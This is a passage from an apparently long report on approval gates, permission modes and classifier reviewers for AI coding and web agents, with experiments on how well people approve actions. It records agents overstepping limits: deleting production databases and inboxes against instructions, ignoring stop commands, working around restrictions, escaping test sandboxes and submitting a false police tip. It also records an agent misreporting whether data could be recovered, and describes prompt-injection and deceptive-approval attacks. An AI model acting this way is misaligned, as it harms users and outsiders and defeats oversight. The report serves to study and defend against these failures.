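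*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) puts a version number on the agent's authority as a whole. A trading agent might get an order approved under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, the market becomes far more volatile than it was in any test of the agent. The system lowers the agent's trading limit and moves to version 42. The gate in front of the broker then rejects the queued order, even though nobody edited a rule or revoked anything.

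Such a system can react only to changes it monitors. Adding conditions causes more refusals, some over changes that do not matter. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests for reauthorization wear people down until they grant broad, lasting permissions.

EffectMatch also checks what the action did. A database may contain a trigger, a stored instruction that runs automatically when certain data changes. Marking the invoice as paid might set off a trigger that adds a notification nobody approved. EffectMatch keeps the database's changes provisional while it compares them with the approved list, and cancels them all if anything is extra, missing or different. This works only if the changes can still be reversed. If an outside service has already sent a payment, EffectMatch can stop the later steps but cannot recover the money.

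The table compares the designs that come with proofs or tests.

| Design | What it keeps apart from the agent | Proof or test | Left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues | The approval, on the user's phone, and the execution, in a gateway | Computer-checked proofs; swapping or reusing an approval failed in scripted attacks | Floods of requests still won approval in 45% to 60% of simulated runs |
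| Wu and colleagues | The decision, the grant and its use | 49 checks on a money-transfer example, plus the simultaneous attempts | Whether the recorded request is what the person wanted |
| *Agenra* | The issuing of permits | A theorem about exact, single use | Whether the issuer is trustworthy |
| Zhang and colleagues | The list of approved results and the record of actual ones | Stopped every incorrect change tested on 206 business tasks | Effects outside the systems it can observe or reverse |
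| Shajari | The current limit on the agent's authority | Scenario tests in one simulated trading system | Other fields of use |
| Uchibeke | The policy check | Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one | Referral to a person, which is specified but not built |

Uchibeke's result is the least informative about the gate, though it looks the most dramatic, because the two groups of attackers faced different policies. A strict policy would lower the success rate wherever it was enforced. The proofs are more informative, but they hold only if every route to the protected action passes through the gate, which depends on how each company sets up its systems. Even if the executed action matches the approved one exactly, the approver may not have understood the request.

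### What the approver sees

An agent that writes its own approval request can describe a harmful action as a harmless one. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user had asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. The agent's description left out the copy, and all 15 models approved the request. All 15 refused when they were shown a card that the gateway had built from the actual tool call, with both recipients in its title.

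Across 23 harmful requests, the models refused 30% when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. Refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 16%, but most of these occurred because the models objected to placeholder text the researchers had used for the messages. Without those cases, the rate would have been 2%. The experiment had no human approvers, so it does not show how much a better card would help them.

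The card included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box made almost no difference to the language models. The researchers also simulated an approver that believed the explanation whenever the card showed it. This approver let through 54% of attacks when the explanation was shown, the same share as with no card at all, and 5% when the explanation was removed. Leaving out the explanation is therefore safer when nobody knows how carefully the approver reads, although it can hide a good reason for an unusual request.

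Surapani and colleagues would show the approver the operation, its target and arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. They would also offer choices besides yes and no, such as narrowing the request. Some products already offer such choices. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval mechanisms, describes a LangChain interface that lets the approver edit an action's parameters before approving it. But an approver who does this becomes the action selector for the edited version, which no second person has reviewed.

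### Which actions need a person?

If every tool call needed approval, people would soon approve without reading. Surapani and colleagues propose sorting tool calls into tiers by their consequences. Low-risk reading needs only a narrow credential and a log. The service checks medium-risk operations automatically. Payments, deletions, permission changes, messages to outsiders and software deployments go back to the person responsible for the decision.

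A fixed list of tools cannot sort actions into these tiers, because a call's risk depends on its arguments and on what came before it. For example, sending an email is routine unless the agent has already read a confidential file. Surapani and colleagues therefore suggest scoring each call on several kinds of risk, including whether untrusted text influenced it. They would keep absolute prohibitions separate, so that a favourable score cannot override them.

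Some systems let the agent decide when to ask a person for approval. According to the survey of approval mechanisms, Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a policy in which an agent refers a decision to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold. This may catch decisions the agent is unsure about, but it misses those where the agent is confidently wrong, and it lets the action selector control whether the gate closes at all.

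### Permission modes in coding agents

Coding agents mostly use mode authorization, which the user grants by picking a setting. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists six modes for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | The user decides on each |
| Accept edits | Also file changes, including deletions, inside the working folder | The user decides on most |
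| Plan | Reading and research | Edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, most edits in the working folder, and whatever a second model approves | The second model blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions the user approved in advance | The software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few still need approval, such as deleting the home folder |

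Since a recent version, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code start in auto mode unless a user or organization has chosen another mode. Auto mode resembles weapons tight in air defence, with the second model doing the identifying. The protection in both cases depends on how accurate the identification is.

A single answer can approve both an action and a mode. When Claude Code presents a plan, one option is to approve it and continue in auto mode. The user has read the plan but not the individual commands that will follow. A prompt about a single shell command can also offer to approve the command and switch the whole session to auto mode. A user focused on the command may pick that option without thinking about the mode, much as the Patriot director thought about readiness and not about the automatic mode.

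Two settings control Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write files and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting. OpenAI lists three common policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask, so the sandbox is the only gate, and giving Codex full access removes that too.

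The right to change the mode is a form of arming authority, so the agent should not have it. Claude Code ignores a project's own configuration files if they would start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot arm the agent that opens it. Administrators can also disable either mode for a whole organization. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a similar restriction on the company's own staff, whose requirements file prevents them from running Codex without a sandbox.

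When an agent in auto or bypass mode tries to delete a critical folder from the terminal, Claude Code normally asks the user and refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. Patriot's automatic mode has the opposite default and fires if nobody intervenes.

### A classifier in place of the approver

The second model in auto mode is a classifier that marks proposed actions as allowed or blocked. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

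Anthropic describes a classifier that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step. This second stage allows many harmless actions that the first one blocked, but it also lets through a few additional dangerous ones. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

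The classifier cannot approve a dangerous action on its own authority and only determines what the user authorized. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) does not authorize deleting a batch of them. "You can force-push" is also too broad, because overwriting shared history is dangerous on some branches and harmless on others. The user has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action. These rules come close to an exact grant, but a model interprets them and no fingerprint enforces them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark as permission for the action.

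Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It removes the agent's own messages so that the agent cannot argue for its action. An agent might write that the user had implicitly agreed, or that a file was certainly its own, and this could mislead the classifier. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, which could include a hostile web page or email. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier never reads the file, but it still sees the agent try to send out passwords when the user did not ask it to.

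Without this material, the classifier has no way to check some actions. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the agent may have found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested the alternatives on its collection of overreaching actions. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse. When it was shown only tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

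OpenAI made a different choice for Codex. *Auto-review* describes a separate Codex agent that reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. The reviewer sees the main agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to the agent's arguments and to any hostile text in the results. OpenAI gives the decision to a reviewer that only has to judge whether the action should run, because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

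Agents that delegate work need extra checks. A helper agent receives its orders from the main agent, and those orders look like the user's to a classifier that sees only the helper. In auto mode, the classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, when it can still compare the order with the user's request. The invoice agent passed on a stranger's instruction at this step. The classifier also reviews the helper's work at the end, but a problem found then only triggers a warning because the actions have already happened.

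A separate reviewer may still share the main agent's blind spots. Codex's reviewer is also a Codex agent, and Claude Code's classifier is normally another Claude model. If the usual classifier model is unavailable or an organization's policy excludes it, Claude Code generally uses the model running the session. The same model then chooses the action and approves it. If that model misunderstands the command, withholding the agent's messages from the reviewer does not help.

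## Who catches more dangerous actions, a human approver or a classifier?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so a classifier now gives the approvals that users used to give. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change, most of which compares the classifier with ordinary users answering approval prompts.

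The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The researchers gave the same commands to the classifier.

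The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

### What the person adds

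Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. Of those 943, the classifier blocks 800 that the person allows, the person blocks 6 that the classifier allows, and both block the other 137.

The testers also caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. But 6 is a small number, and Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so one deceptive command shown to many testers could account for much of the overlap in what they and the classifier missed.

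The result would be very different if a person reviewed only what the classifier blocked and could overrule it. Going by the testers' answers, this arrangement would stop only the 137 commands (13%) that both the tester and the classifier rejected. A warning from the classifier would presumably make people more careful than these testers, who saw none.

### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers were not protecting their own code. Anyone who thought the test environment was disposable had little reason to refuse a command that would wreck it, so 13.6% may understate how often developers stop dangerous commands in their own projects. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, which could have raised the rate. To match the classifier, developers would have to stop dangerous commands in their own projects more than six times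 as often as the testers did.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when agents work for longer without interruption. It also does not report how often the human approvers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's result, because in March 2026 Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees.

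The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. Part of the drop could also come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly see more prompts and are more likely to reach 50.

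Fatigue cannot be the main problem, however, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they were fresh. By a rough calculation, a shorter queue would help only a little. If a person catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first half of a 100-prompt session and 5% in the second, the average is 11%. If a filter cut the session to ten prompts but still passed on nine in ten of the dangerous commands, the person would catch about 15% of all dangerous commands (0.9 × 17%).

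### What users approve in practice

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. This rate alone does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect approver would accept 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was still 61%. Reviewing code does not protect against a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because the damage may never appear in the code.

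Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to skip close review. Of these developers, 70% often approved some actions without it, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

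Repeated approval is also a poor guide to what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that people may keep approving actions because they are tired. A tool that grants standing permission after a run of approvals could therefore keep allowing actions that someone approved only out of fatigue.

The realistic alternative to a classifier is often no review, because many users have stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

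People respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must be requests for a better plan rather than reactions to danger, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions. But it shows that the same users will read a proposal and push back when it concerns what they want done. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's ability to stop such actions once they could see them did not improve to the same degree. Reviewing a plan may help more by changing what the agent attempts than by improving later checks.

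### Why flagged sessions can mislead

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data, and had a model grade them. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

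These are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing harm across all sessions also requires knowing how often the safety systems flagged each kind. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones. The flagged sessions would then include 63 harmful manual ones and 72 harmful automatic ones, which reverses the ranking. This happens whenever the systems flag automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Neither share includes harm that the systems never flagged.

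The users also chose their own mode. In March, Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice kept the riskiest work in manual mode. Serious accidents would be more common in manual mode even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. The comparison is therefore consistent with the experiment's result but adds little evidence for it.

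### How often the classifier is wrong

The classifier's 89% catch rate in the August experiment is for clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic's March test used 52 actions in which a real agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, which is consistent with the 11% it missed in August. Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier between the two tests.

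The classifier's main weakness is reading consent too broadly. The August experiment probably tested this very little, since a clearly dangerous command inserted by researchers is unlikely to resemble anything the tester had asked for. A human approver should have the greatest advantage over a classifier in judging consent, because developers know what their own requests meant.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore includes some actions that people caught, which shows that people sometimes catch dangerous actions, but it can't be used to estimate how often. Anthropic itself wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

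Part of the 17% miss rate comes from Anthropic's decision to accept more dangerous actions in order to interrupt ordinary work less often. The classifier's quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of these actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That choice suits routine coding better than work on a production database.

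Error rates also depend heavily on the task. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode allowed 81% of unauthorized actions, a figure they say is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to attack Claude models in auto mode through instructions hidden in web pages and other content failed. The classifier contributed little to this result, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time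 on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. Automatic review was associated with a larger change in OpenAI's Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer on.

### Asking people less often

If people approve badly because they get too many requests, fewer requests should help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with a simulation of a reviewer who tires, so that beyond some point, sending more actions for review reduces safety. The simulation assumes that the reviewer gets worse with fatigue, and the paper names a study with real reviewers as the next step.

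*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the effects of asking users for permission more or less often. 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

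People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In a second group, a model approved eight actions itself and left ten to the participant, who blocked 53.9%. People did not catch more when they had fewer prompts, although 18 short decisions may not be enough to tire anyone.

The second group also shows that people with the final say can let through overreach that a model flags. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had simply blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

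A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The group still felt as much in control as the other groups did.

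Some of those approvals were reasonable. In each group, at least 84% of the people asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task did not require but many travellers would welcome. Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because their prompts described each action in plain language, or because 7 of the 18 actions they saw were overreach, compared with one prompt in a long session for Anthropic's testers, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

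In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that stopped for confirmation at chosen points during a task. Compared with checking only at the end, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. But the researchers chose the stopping points to save time, so an agent would not necessarily stop before a dangerous action that is quick to approve.

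### Showing people more

An approver may also fail because the prompt leaves out information the approver needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

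Kodathala and colleagues showed that language models refuse far more harmful requests when they see the real tool call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the approver knows how the agent made the file.

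Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The researchers gave each of four groups a different display.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
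| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but left the approver to judge whether this broke the instruction. Its advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with it than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The overall fall in unsafe requests approved, from 55% to 24%, is much harder to explain by chance. Better information therefore helps human approvers, though it doubled the time per decision, and people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests with the best display.

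The software that assembled the evidence could also block actions by itself. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and with one agent it cut the rate of unsafe results from 43.3% to 5.0%. The volunteers saw different test cases, so their rates are not directly comparable with these. Still, software that can work out an action's consequence well enough to explain it to a person can often block the action too.

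More information can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested ways of showing an agent's work. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's reasonable-looking process. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier to prevent a similar mistake.

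Checking finished work has the same problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks missed. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

Human supervision works in some settings. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people overseeing an agent were better at avoiding manipulative web pages, although supervising took up attention. A person can see such tricks on the screen, but the danger in a shell command may depend on files and systems the approver cannot see.

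### An approver nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested the kind of approver a strict gate would use. That person would be trained for the job, know the system at risk, and have time to investigate. They would receive only a few requests, each with a clear account of its consequences. Anthropic's testers saw routine prompts about code that was not theirs. Hossain and colleagues explained the requests well, but their approvers were untrained volunteers, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but its experiment does not show how well they would do it.

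A good human approver could stop many of the dangerous commands that a classifier allows. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' study, people stopped 76% of unsafe requests. If an approver stopped the same share of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed in Anthropic's experiment, the two together would stop about 97%. That is probably optimistic, because commands that a classifier misses may be harder for people to catch too. The approver would also have to review the higher-consequence actions that the classifier allows, since reviewing only blocked actions would not catch any that it missed.

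Making requests rare would prevent fatigue, but approvers might come to expect that every request was fine, as the crews at Minot did. If only one request in 200 were dangerous, an approver who saw five a week would meet a dangerous one about every nine months. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that alertness fades quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure. These numbers are small and concern code, not approvals. A company could measure the effect on its own approvers by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request, as Anthropic's researchers did, and recording who refuses it.

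## How have AI agents acted without the approval they were meant to need?

In several of the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, an AI agent did damage before anyone had seen what it was about to do. The agent was supposed to get approval first, but nothing in the system enforced this, so nobody had the chance to refuse. The cases below are grouped by what the approval process lacked, because that determines what would have stopped the agent.

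### No second person: Kiro

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. According to GeekWire's account of the report, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to the system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

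According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, employees told the newspaper that Kiro could do this because AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but these engineers did not have to get it. A senior employee said that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening, and called the result "entirely foreseeable".

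Amazon blames the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions an account carries), and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

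Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts differ more about blame than about permissions. In both, one engineer's role was enough to make a destructive change to a live system. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have made the same change by hand. But if the Financial Times is right, the engineers asked for a repair and Kiro chose the deletion, which nobody else had to approve. A second approver would have been useful whether a person or a program chose the change.

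Kiro requests authorization by default, but this doesn't replace that second approver, because the request goes to the engineer who is running the agent and wants the task finished. Users can also configure which actions Kiro may take. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether Kiro requested authorization on the day of the outage. Either the engineer approved the request or someone had configured Kiro not to ask.

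The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in another part of Amazon.

Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* finds this hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. A company can reasonably add a check after an employee's mistake, but the new rule does suggest that one engineer could previously reach production without review. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. If the peer approves only access, which is a mode authorization, an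 agent with that access could still choose to delete an environment. A peer who had to approve each destructive change could have refused this one.

An agent can also acquire authority that nobody meant to give it. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent doing a routine task at the startup PocketOS in April 2026. The agent found a credential in the code it was reading, used it to reach the production database, and deleted the database and the backups. The account is second-hand and appeared on a community site, so its details are less certain than those of the Amazon case. If the deletion did take nine seconds, a stop button would have been almost useless. Another unsupervised agent, with access to a production server, reportedly erased the finished season of a television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes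 TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

### A gate made only of words: Replit and OpenClaw

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which builds software from requests in ordinary language, deleted a live database without approval. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent had also been told to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

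Like a weapons control status, the freeze was only an order. Replit's agent had it in its instructions but could still change the production database. To enforce the freeze, Replit's software would have had to take away that ability until Lemkin restored it.

Lemkin recovered the deleted data himself, although the agent had told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records the data loss as permanent. Lemkin's own report of the recovery is better evidence, because the entry's summary is AI-generated.

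Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". This explanation deserves little weight, because a language model can produce a plausible motive for almost anything when asked, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered. The record of which commands it ran, and with what permissions, is much more useful.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company also announced three repairs:

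- automatic separation of the development database from the production one;
- better tools for restoring earlier versions;
- a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without putting live code at risk.

Masad said separating the development copy from production would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. This is the strongest of the three measures because it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. An agent that can reach only the development copy cannot delete customers' data. But developers eventually have to move their changes into production, and if the agent can do that without approval, it can include a destructive change. Better restoration limits the harm after a deletion. The planning mode protects more if the software takes away the agent's tools for making changes than if it just tells the model to plan.

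In February 2026, an AI agent called OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue ran the agent on her own computer and had asked it to look through an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her main one.

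Yue said the agent lost her instruction when it condensed its conversation history, which may also explain why the trial didn't reveal the problem. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent summarizes older material when its history gets too long. A small inbox may never produce a history that long. If so, the weeks of good behaviour showed only that the agent followed instructions while its history was short, and it lost hers the first time the history had to be summarized.

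Yue noticed what was happening and told the agent several times to stop, but it kept going, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her commands to stop had the same weakness as her original instruction, since both depended on how the agent interpreted them, while shutting the program down on the machine did not.

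The agent later apologized and promised, "It won't happen again," according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Like the instruction, that promise is only text in a conversation, and the next summary could drop it. A credential that let the agent read and label emails but not delete them would have protected the inbox even after the instruction was gone.

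### Restrictions the agent did not respect

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways that nobody had authorized. In different cases, the model ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that the owners had restricted, and exceeded the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed that summer.

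Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A gate's refusal may therefore not stop the agent. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way to do the task, but a persistent agent might look for another unsafe way, which makes any route the gate doesn't cover more dangerous.

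One case closely resembles the separation between preparing an action and releasing it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a model that was meant to stop before submitting forms on a government website, but submitted them. The model was able to submit the forms itself, so whether it stopped depended on the model.

In the best-known case, by contrast, no rule forbade what the agent did. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's explanation, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions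 banned several kinds of action, including purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending in forms.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a list of forbidden actions allows any action its writer forgot to include, and that the mistake can go unnoticed. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so a filter unrelated to Anthropic limited the harm. If submissions had been forbidden by default, the agent could have read any page but submitted nothing until someone approved the site or form.

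Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some evaluations offline and began moving internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure. It is changing its training too, but acknowledges that training alone is not yet enough. Its new blocking tools stopped all the described cases in tests, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built them, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would catch a new kind of action.

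The more severe incidents from the summer had a simpler cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The test environments were supposed to be sealed, and Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. This was a common-cause failure, because the same misconfiguration opened the route out and made the instructions false, which gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

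Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and for most evaluations had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a false claim can mislead the model.

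This classifier might not have caught the police tip. The agent was supposed to be using the web, where sending a form is routine. Deciding that this form was off limits requires judging the consequences for people outside the task.

### A reviewer who refused

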